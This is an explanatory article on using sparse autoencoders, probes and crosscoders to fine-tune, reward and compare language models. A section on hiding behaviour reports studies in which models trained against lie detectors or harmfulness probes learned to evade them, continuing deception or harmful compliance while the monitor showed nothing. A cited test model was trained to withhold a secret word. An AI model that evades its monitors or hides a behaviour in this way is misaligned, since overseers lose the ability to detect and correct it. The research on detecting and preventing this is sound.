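Wang and colleagues accept that the number of features at a single layer doesn't predict the score, and instead compare how features and scores are distributed across layers. They fit three overlapping bell curves to the distribution of features across R1-Distill's layers and three to the distribution of scores. The centres nearly coincide, at layers 4.9, 14.5 and 22.7 for the features and 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0 for the scores. They conclude that the distribution of features robustly predicts the distribution of performance.

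However, three curves fitted to any nearly even spread over layers 2 to 27 would have centres near layers 6, 14.5 and 23, because each would cover about a third of the range. The spreads do look nearly even, as the team reports entropies of 3.194 and 3.202, close to the 3.258 (ln 26) of a perfectly even spread over 26 layers. The match would have been more convincing if it had failed for features unrelated to reasoning, but the team didn't test any.

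It is unclear whether the layer matters, because the best and worst layers differ by 3.9 points, while the four checkpoints from layer 18 alone differ by up to 4.4.

### Generic autoencoders and borrowed adapters

The comparison between kinds of SAE gives the team's explanation more support. When the team used the public SAE without training it on the question-and-answer texts, the best checkpoint scored 44.99%. Fine-tuning that SAE on activations from Tina-STILL raised the score to 47.28%, and training a new one from scratch gave 47.36%. The averages over the checkpoints were 43.8%, 46.2% and 45.7%, respectively. Fitting the SAE to these texts may therefore help.

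The team thinks a generic SAE doesn't capture the reasoning patterns in the data. But an SAE trained on general text will also make different, and perhaps larger, reconstruction errors on such unusual texts, so the adapters would learn to compensate for different errors. The paper reports no reconstruction errors that could distinguish the two explanations. Even with the generic SAE, the gain over R1-Distill was almost four points, more than half the gain with the specially trained SAEs.

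Two further experiments tested whether the effect carries over to other data and models. In the first, the team trained the SAE on STILL and then tuned R1-Distill on one of four other datasets that overlap with it. The best checkpoints scored between 48.6% and 49.5%, slightly above the Tina models that had RL training on those datasets. More tuning didn't help. On DeepScaleR, the first checkpoint, after about a quarter of a pass through the data, scored 48.77%, and none of the nine later ones exceeded 46.8%. A student model learning from a teacher would normally improve with more training, at least for a while.

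In the second experiment, the team trained the adapters on a different model and attached them to R1-Distill only for the test. Adapters from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave 47.86%, and those from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 47.54%. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that abstract reasoning ability is a separate component, which an engineer can plug into any model of the same family that has the necessary knowledge.

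This result counts against the idea that the adapters hold reasoning ability from a reasoning model. Adapters trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most basic of the three models, worked about as well as those trained on R1-Distill. If the choice of layer, source model, dataset or target makes little difference, the simplest explanation is that many small changes of this kind improve R1-Distill's scores.

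### Other explanations for the gain

One possible explanation is that the model becomes more robust, because the adapters learn to keep its predictions stable despite the SAE's reconstruction error. Engineers often add noise during training for a similar reason. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so a model that is less sensitive to small disturbances might make fewer errors. If so, the SAE helps by disturbing the model during training, and it doesn't matter what its features represent.

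The adapters might also make the model's predictions sharper. If R1-Distill gives its preferred token a probability of 80% and the SAE's errors reduce this to 60%, the adapters learn to restore the 80% by multiplying the token's odds by 2.67. Once the SAE is removed, the adapters may still multiply the odds by the same amount, raising the probability to 91%. The model would then behave as if it had a lower sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Picking fewer of these tokens could lead to more correct answers without any new ability. This explanation assumes that training compares the adapted model with the original one, but the published formula doesn't specify whether the adapters are also active in the run without the SAE.

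A third possibility is that the answers changed in length. In the steering experiments by Galichin and colleagues, amplifying a single feature made a reasoning model's answers up to about a fifth longer, and accuracy often rose as well. Adapters in every layer could easily change the length too. Either longer or shorter answers could help, because a small reasoning model can lose points by stopping too early or by reaching the length limit before it gives an answer. The Resa paper doesn't report answer lengths.

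These explanations are untested, and more than one could be true. They are plausible partly because small reasoning models seem easy to improve. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which RL brought out reasoning with a single training example, or even with incorrect rewards, as evidence that the ability was already in the model and could be elicited inexpensively. But if incorrect rewards can elicit it, a gain after SAE-Tuning is weak evidence that the SAE supplied the right features.

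### Controls that would separate the explanations

The paper varies the SAE's training, the source, the layer and the data, but it always uses a real SAE. Several experiments could show whether the features matter:

- **An untrained SAE.** The team could insert an SAE with random weights, or one trained on shuffled activations, and tune the adapters in the same way. A similar gain would rule out learned features as the cause.
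- **Matched noise.** Random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error would test the robustness explanation. It would also be a fairer comparison than an untrained SAE, which might damage the activations far more than a trained one.
- **Removed features.** The engineers could delete the supposed reasoning features from the SAE before tuning, and delete equally active features in a second run. Only the first deletion should reduce the gain if the team is right.
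- **Wrong answers.** Since the loss doesn't reward correctness, texts with incorrect answers might work equally well.
- **An adjusted R1-Distill.** Testing the untrained model at several temperatures and length limits, with repeated runs, would show how much of the gain is available without any training, and would replace the single baseline score.

None of this would cost much. The team reports that training and evaluating one model on STILL costs about $5, so ten runs with an untrained SAE would cost about $50, less than the $130 it spent on the experiment with 26 layers.

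## Features as penalties, negative examples and rewards in training

SAE-Tuning inserts a whole SAE into the model without specifying which of its features matter. Other methods pick a few features with a known meaning and use them in the training objective. Engineers can penalise a feature's activation, amplify it to produce bad answers that are then penalised in reinforcement learning, or use features to calculate a reward.

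### A penalty against switching languages

Ordinary SFT does little to stop a multilingual model from putting Chinese characters into an Arabic or Thai answer, because it trains the model on good answers without any explicit signal against the wrong language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) added that signal in *SASFT*. They had noticed that a Chinese-language feature becomes more active in the tokens just before a model switches to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last token before the switch made switches less common, while subtracting an English feature had little effect.

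From the features that best separate one language from the others, the team takes the top two in each of the last two layers. It then adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_{s,j}\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state from a training text in some other language $j$, and $f_s(x)$ is the encoder's score for feature $s$ before the SAE sets negative values to zero. The threshold $\alpha_{s,j}$ is the feature's average score in language $j$. If a Chinese feature averages −2 on Thai text and scores 3 at some token, the penalty at that token is 5. Scores of −2 or below add no penalty. Setting every threshold to zero usually worked less well. On Gemma-2-2B, it even raised the share of answers that switched to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%.

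Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 110,000 or 210,000 examples to reduce switching to Chinese, Russian or Korean, for a total of 30 comparisons. They counted an answer as switched if it contained any character in the wrong script, and checked about 30,000 answers per comparison. One baseline adds GRPO after SFT, with a reward for staying in the right language. Another, the token penalty, lowers the probability of every token in the unwanted language and needs no SAE. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to Chinese after training on 110,000 examples. The last column gives SASFT's average change from SFT on seven multilingual benchmarks, in points.

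| Model | SFT | SFT + GRPO | SFT + token penalty | SASFT | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −0.2 |

Over all 30 comparisons, SASFT reduced switching by an average of 64%, compared with 31% for the token penalty. It beat the token penalty every time and GRPO in all but two cases. SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 comparisons, although the abstract describes cuts of that size as consistent. The reduction was smallest for Qwen3-8B with Chinese, where the rate fell from about eight answers in 1,000 to six.

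The token penalty is a good baseline because it targets the same fault directly, but it does not show whether the SAE was necessary. An engineer could instead penalise the difference between the average hidden states of Chinese and other texts, and none of the baselines does this.

SASFT corrects a defect with little change to general ability. Of 35 benchmark scores, 19 rose, 15 fell and one stayed the same, and the average change was 0.1 points.

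### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) change the hidden state instead of the loss. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes a chosen direction $d$, scaled to length one, while the model trains:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Throughout fine-tuning, engineers apply the same edit that removed direction C from the toy hidden state, so the model has to fit the training data without using the removed direction. They stop applying the edit once training ends.

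Concept ablation is meant for data that a model could learn from in more than one way. If the correct answers in a dataset also happen to be the most flattering ones, a model might learn to be correct, to flatter, or both. Removing a flattery direction should make flattery harder to learn. The method therefore aims to prevent a defect rather than to raise a score. Its weakness is that a concept may be spread over several directions, and the model can still use any that the engineers missed. SASFT instead leaves the direction in place and penalises it only when it is unusually strong.

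### Steered answers as negative examples

Models sometimes repeat the same passage endlessly. Reinforcement learning could penalize this, but such answers rarely appear among the samples, so *Qwen-Scope* uses steering to produce them on purpose.

The Qwen team first tried the opposite, steering the model towards better answers for training to reward. That proved difficult. Steering alone didn't produce correct answers to problems that need precise reasoning in several steps, and it could make the text less fluent, which the model might then have learned to imitate. Bad answers are easier to induce, and their fluency doesn't matter if the model is learning to avoid them. The final procedure is:

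1. Collect answers in which the model got stuck. For each repeated token, compare the feature activations at its first and last occurrence, and keep the features that increased most.
2. Check these features by steering. Amplifying them should cause repetition in normal answers, and suppressing them should reduce it in answers that tend to repeat.
3. During reinforcement learning, sample all but one of the answers to each problem normally. Amplify a repetition feature while the model writes the last one.
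4. Score the whole group and update the model as usual.

The team decided against a SASFT-style penalty because the same features activate during useful repetition, such as copying out the options of a multiple-choice question. Penalising them could have damaged that ability.

The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the steered answer affects the advantages of the whole group. If a model gets eight normal answers right, their advantages are all zero. If a steered answer that earns no reward replaces one of them, the mean reward becomes 0.875 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The steered answer then has an advantage of −2.65, and each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38.

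On about 10,000 held-out prompts, endless repetition fell sharply early in training and reached a very low level in all three models tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The paper plots these rates without giving exact figures, but it reports scores on benchmarks including MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. The last column below shows the average difference, in points, between the two kinds of training on the other five benchmarks.

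| Model | MGSM before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with steered answers | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

The main result is again a corrected defect, but the gains on MGSM may be a real improvement. The three models scored 5.9, 1.4 and 4.8 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This could be because a model that no longer gets stuck repeating itself finishes more of its solutions. The steered answers also make some easy problems useful for training, which might help even a model that never repeated itself. All three models got worse at following instructions, scoring 0.7 to 2.1 points lower on IFEval than before training.

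The Qwen team compared its method only with ordinary reinforcement learning. To test whether the feature is needed, engineers could make the negative examples without it, by repeating one sentence of a normal answer up to the length limit.

The Qwen-Scope technical report says that steered negative examples don't uniformly improve general ability. This is more cautious than Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen-Scope, which suggests that interpretability could become one of the main drivers of model development.

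### A reward model built on features

No program can check whether an answer is kind, clear or responsible, so developers usually train a reward model for these qualities on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Most reward models are language models with a final layer that turns the last hidden state into a single score. SARM, introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), calculates the score from SAE features instead.

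They first train an SAE at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the hidden state at the end of each sentence, where they expect to find the meaning of the whole sentence. They then discard the later layers, freeze the SAE's encoder and add one weight $w_i$ for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the feature activations at the last token of the answer:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

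Training adjusts these weights and the remaining layers of the language model to give preferred answers higher rewards than rejected ones. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

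Because the reward is a simple sum, an engineer can see which features raised or lowered it and can change their weights. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left other scores largely unchanged. Reading the texts that activate a feature can also expose problems. For a feature labelled "ethical considerations", these texts include a routine offer to answer further questions, so its positive weight may partly reward polite endings.

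The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise the better answer. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, scored 71.8, and the best other model in the comparison scored 72.5. The largest SARM has 4.3 billion parameters, fewer than any of the open models it was compared with. Over two-thirds of its lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers. SARM did worse on factuality and safety. Two smaller versions, built on a three-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2.

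The scores for the other models come from the public leaderboard, so they reflect differences in training as well as in architecture. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced SARM's score to 68.4. This is good evidence that pretraining the encoder helps, but a random layer is a weak baseline. There is no control using an ordinary reward model with the same layers and training data, which would calculate its score directly from the hidden state.

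SARM scored higher as a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use it to train a language model, so nobody knows whether its rewards lead to better answers.

### Rewards from trained probes

A later method, which the interpretability company Goodfire calls reinforcement learning from feature rewards, does train a language model on internal signals. Despite the name, it uses probes, not SAE features. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a particular property from a model's hidden states.

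Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the method to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as facts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims made by Gemma-3-12B. With these labels, they trained one probe to find factual claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, they use a separate prompt to have Gemma keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these scores with Gemma's own ratings of clarity and relevance.

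The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 come from correcting claims that the probes flag, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the improvement therefore requires running the probes alongside the model. The 58% figure also relies on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and choosing the best.

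The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so its 10-point reduction didn't come from saying less. MMLU fell by two points, but scores on most standard benchmarks moved by less than half a point, so the training mainly corrected a defect.

The method also makes the reward cheaper. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the team estimates that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The team didn't train a model with the more expensive reward, so it's unclear how much worse the cheaper reward makes the model, if at all. The probes were also better at choosing fixes than Gemma was when asked to grade its own. When each method chose among 256 fixes, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

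### When a model learns to hide a behaviour

Training against a feature can lower its activation in two ways. The model can stop the unwanted behaviour, or it can continue the behaviour in a form that the feature doesn't detect. In the second case, the behaviour remains and developers can no longer use the feature to find it.

This is a minor worry for the language and repetition experiments, because anyone can check the text for Chinese characters or endless loops. In the repetition experiment, the reward depends on the text rather than the feature, so hiding the feature would not increase the reward. The danger is greater with lies, which are hard to recognise from the answer alone.

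Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured it using 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on a model's hidden states, then used it to help decide which answers the training should favour. A truthful answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, the average lie is worth

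$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p,$$

which is more than the truth only if $p$ is below one third. A detector that catches 80% of lies thus makes honesty the better policy, unless the model discovers which lies it misses.

Some models learned to evade the detector. With GRPO, which lets a model try out new answers, over 85% of answers were deceptive in some settings. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers and explores much less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector based on SAE features, but it was generally less accurate than one that used the hidden states directly. Weaker detectors make evasion more likely, so this is a reason to prefer ordinary probes.

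The detector read the original model's hidden states, so the trained model couldn't evade it by changing its own hidden states, only by writing lies that the detector missed. As a safeguard, Prasad and colleagues also run their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, but their model could still evade them by writing false claims that the probes miss. They found that it learned to fix its claims instead, though they accept that more training might change this. Gemini's grading, which doesn't use the probes, supports their finding, although the probes learned from labels that Gemini supplied.

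If the probes instead read the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can change those states as well as its text. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the training loss against fixed probes could fall to zero while the model continued to comply with harmful requests. New probes could still detect the harmfulness, so the hidden states still contained that information. Updating the probes throughout training worked better, reducing harmful and dishonest answers while keeping them detectable. However, the model often gave empty or disrupted answers instead of clearly refusing, because a probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

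The training method matters too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after DPO with probes, but adding a probe penalty to SFT did no better than the baselines and led to partial evasion of the probes. SASFT also adds a fixed internal measure to the SFT loss, so its success with stray Chinese characters is weak evidence that the approach would work against deception. Updating the detector during training might help, but retraining an SAE with hundreds of millions of parameters takes far more computation than refitting a small probe.

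## Comparing models, checkpoints and benchmarks

Most of the methods above start from a behaviour or subject that engineers have already chosen. Model diffing can help them choose. They compare the internals of two models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, and look for features that differ. If they know what a training run changed, they can try to keep the useful changes and correct the rest. Engineers can also use features to compare benchmarks, which may reduce the testing needed for each new version.

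### How a crosscoder sorts features

Two SAEs trained separately on two models are hard to compare, because each divides its model's hidden states into features in its own way. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one dictionary on both models. It reads the hidden states of both models on the same text and computes a single list of feature activations $z_j$. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model:

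$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If only the chat model uses a feature, the crosscoder has no need for a base direction, and its length should fall to zero. The usual score compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

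Two directions of equal length give 0.5. Lengths of 2 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model give 0.975. By convention, features above 0.9 are chat-only, those below 0.1 are base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that appear to be chat-only in the original kind of crosscoder also exist in the base model. Two errors cause this, and both result from the sparsity penalty, which for each feature is its activation times the combined length of its two directions.

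The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's hidden state and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. The crosscoder then minimizes its loss by shrinking a contribution of size $a$ to $a - 0.2$, or to zero if $a$ is below 0.2. The chat contribution becomes 0.8 and the base contribution becomes zero, so a feature that both models use looks new in the chat model.

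The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept that both models share with a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 has the same penalty as two separate features with one such direction each, so training does not favor the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's hidden states:

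$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. Repeating the test on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

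The team compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the test. The corrected crosscoder replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the largest activations across a batch. This rule does not penalize the lengths, and two copies of a concept now use two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the corrected crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

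Minder and colleagues then tested how the features affect predictions by adding them to the base model's hidden states and running the result through the rest of the chat model. They ranked the corrected crosscoder's features by $\Delta_j$ and took the top 3,176. Early in an answer, the more chat-specific half of these closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. All the features together closed 78% of the gap early in an answer and 59% over whole answers.

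But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's hidden state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. Copying the chat model's hidden states only at the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's is a much simpler edit, and it did at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

The corrected crosscoder still has the advantage that its features are readable. One activates when a user states something false, and several activate on different kinds of requests the chat model refuses. However, the crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different texts.

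### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to models that don't share an ancestor. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and shared features. A feature reserved for one model isn't used to reconstruct the other, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

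Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a behaviour they hadn't known to look for. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

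These are a few successes from a long list of candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features reserved for one model don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a synthetic test with known answers, their design found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. The results also vary with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

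### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing its hidden states. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss such changes, since ignoring them hardly affects the reconstruction loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the difference between the two models:

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

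The matrices $W^{\text{ft}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ hold the decoder directions for the fine-tuned and base models. The activations $z_\Delta$ exclude the 20% of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so only the other features can explain the difference. The training text includes answers that the two models wrote, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a simpler design, an ordinary SAE trained only on the difference between the two models' hidden states.

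The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two stated false claims as fact, one was trained not to reveal a secret word, and one preferred cats after training on number sequences. A method succeeded if at least one of its features both activated on relevant texts and changed the model's behaviour when steered.

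Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. Crosscoders with only the batch rule succeeded on four or five (the paper's totals and lists disagree). The next-best method, which like Delta-Crosscoder designates some features as shared, succeeded on six. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones.

To check for false alarms, the team compared a model with an identical copy, and no feature stood out. This is an easy test because the two models do not differ at all on any shared text. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text would be harder and closer to real use.

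The Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use an SAE, did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder. It translates the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models' hidden states into words, and a language model then questions the fine-tuned model to find out what changed. In a test of how well each method's output reveals the purpose of the fine-tuning, the two scored about the same on harmful advice and false beliefs. Both had perfect scores on the secret word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the liking for cats. The comparison is approximate because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens instead of running it. Delta-Crosscoder has the advantage of needing no interactive questioning, but an engineer must first train a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens.

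A comparison improves a model only if someone acts on the results. An engineer could suppress an unwanted feature, penalise it in training or write data to counteract it. Kassem and colleagues made fine-tuned models less harmful by subtracting the feature for harmful advice, though adding it to the base models had a larger effect, making them more harmful. Subtracting the feature repairs damage from fine-tuning, whereas most of the work on reasoning aims to add ability.

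### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's help

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, come closest to turning a comparison into a gain in ability. They ask how much of a reasoning model's advantage over its base model they can rebuild from a few steering vectors. The procedure is:

1. Have the reasoning model answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and average its hidden states over each sentence.
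2. Train a very small SAE on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence. The final versions have between 5 and 15 features. A language model names each one from the sentences that activate it, such as "Applying Known Formulas".
3. Run a set of the reasoning model's answers through the base model and mark each token where the two models would choose differently. Label each of these positions with the SAE feature that is most active in the reasoning model.
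4. For each feature, train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token at those positions. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength.

To answer a new problem, both models predict each next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. Otherwise, the SAE selects a type of reasoning step based on the reasoning model's hidden state, and the base model generates the token while steered with the vector for that type.

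Venhoff and colleagues train the steering vectors separately instead of using the SAE's decoder directions, because a direction that explains variation in hidden states doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. The SAE supplies only the categories, which are unusually stable. On average, 93% of the features matched between five training runs, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work.

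The team tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Another four are DeepSeek distillations, fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the two models in each pair the hybrid closed. A negative number means the hybrid did worse than the base model. The third benchmark is a separate set of 1,000 problems from MATH.

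| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 | 5–7 |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 5–9 |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 6–7 |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 | 12–16 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 | 13–18 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 13–15 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23–24 |
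| QwQ-32B | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 22–29 |

The hybrids closed 76% of the gap on average for the ORZ models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but the four in its table average 8.5%. The average reaches 11% only if QwQ is included.

The ORZ average is high partly because of the small models, whose gaps on competition mathematics are small. ORZ-0.5B is only nine points better than its base model on MATH500. For the two larger ORZ models, the hybrids closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but about half of it on the two sets of MATH problems.

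The fairest comparison between the kinds of training is at 32 billion parameters, where all three reasoning models have the same base model. On MATH500, that base model scored 61%. ORZ-32B scored 95.8% and its hybrid 81.8%, while R1-Distill-32B scored 97.5% and its hybrid only 66.4%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

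This fits the evidence from earlier sections that much of the gain in small reasoning models comes from elicitation. But the difference could have other causes. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid with the distilled model needed steering on about twice as many tokens, so the distilled model may have moved further from its base. The team also acknowledges that its method for training the vectors may suit distilled models less well.

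Answer length is another possibility. The paper reports a limit of 2,048 tokens for every model, yet R1-Distill-8B scored 94.0% on MATH500. In Galichin and colleagues' experiments, the same model used about 3,900 tokens per answer on that benchmark, so the limit should have cut many answers short. If the limit applied only to the base and hybrid models, a hybrid that copied the distilled models' long reasoning could have reached it before answering.

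### What the reasoning model still supplies

The base model writes every token in the hybrid, but the reasoning model determines when to steer and which vector to use. It also supplied the targets for training the vectors and the strength network.

The timing of the hints alone gives the hybrid a lot of information. Suppose that both models always choose their most likely token. If the hybrid copied the reasoning model's token at every disagreement, it would reproduce the reasoning model's answer exactly, because the two models agree everywhere else. The hybrid gets only a hint, not the token, but it gets the hint exactly where the base model would otherwise choose a different token from the reasoning model.

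Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ models, averaging over GSM8K and MATH500. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each version closed.

| Version of the hybrid | ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77 for both |
| Random choice among the trained vectors | 20 to 28 |
| Trained vectors at random positions | −8 and 28 |
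| Random directions of the same length | −28 and −13 |

Both the trained vectors and the choice between them therefore matter. This is better evidence for the SAE's categories than most of the steering experiments provide, but it is incomplete because a randomly chosen vector may push the base model towards the wrong kind of step and hurt its performance. A fairer control would train a single vector for all disagreements, to test whether the categories are needed. Grouping the sentences with an ordinary clustering method would test whether the SAE is needed to find the categories.

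The hybrid isn't a practical way to improve a model. It takes more computation than the reasoning model alone, because both models have to run, and it scores lower in 26 of the 27 comparisons. In the other, which uses the smallest model, the hybrid leads by 0.7 points.

The result could become useful if a small classifier could use the base model's hidden states alone to determine when to steer and with which vector. A developer could then add reasoning to a base model without running a second model. But someone would still have to train a reasoning model to obtain the vectors, and the developer could use that model instead.

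### Texts that one model predicts better

The comparisons described so far require access to both models' hidden states, but *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) needs only the probabilities that two models assign to the words of a text. It represents each word as a vector of 770 numbers. A separate embedding model provides the first 768, which describe the word in its context, and the last two are the models' probabilities for that word. An SAE with 3,000 features then decomposes these vectors. Tjuatja and Neubig scale the probabilities up to 70% of the vector's total magnitude so that the SAE's features reflect them.

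Each feature picks out a group of similar words in similar contexts, such as "were" in "if you were". The method keeps a group if one model's probability is typically at least 0.1 higher than the other's or more than about 2.7 times as high. A language model then describes the group, and the researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

The comparison covered versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, an open model family, on about 80 million words. The larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than its base model at predicting the text as a whole, but it predicted 17 of the 26 groups better, many of them in stories, web markup and set phrases. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had nearly identical overall scores, yet comparing them produced the most groups, which shows that an average can hide many differences that cancel out.

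To test whether the groups also predict what the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig generated 500 texts with each of the 13-billion-parameter models. They counted eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", that one model had predicted better. Six of the eight appeared significantly more often in the texts of the model that had predicted them better.

Many of these differences concern punctuation and formatting, which matter little to most users. A developer could use the method to find kinds of text that a new model handles worse than the previous one, then add more text of those kinds to the training data. Tjuatja and Neubig show that the method finds differences, but they don't test whether fixing them this way improves a model.

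### Redundant questions and overlapping benchmarks

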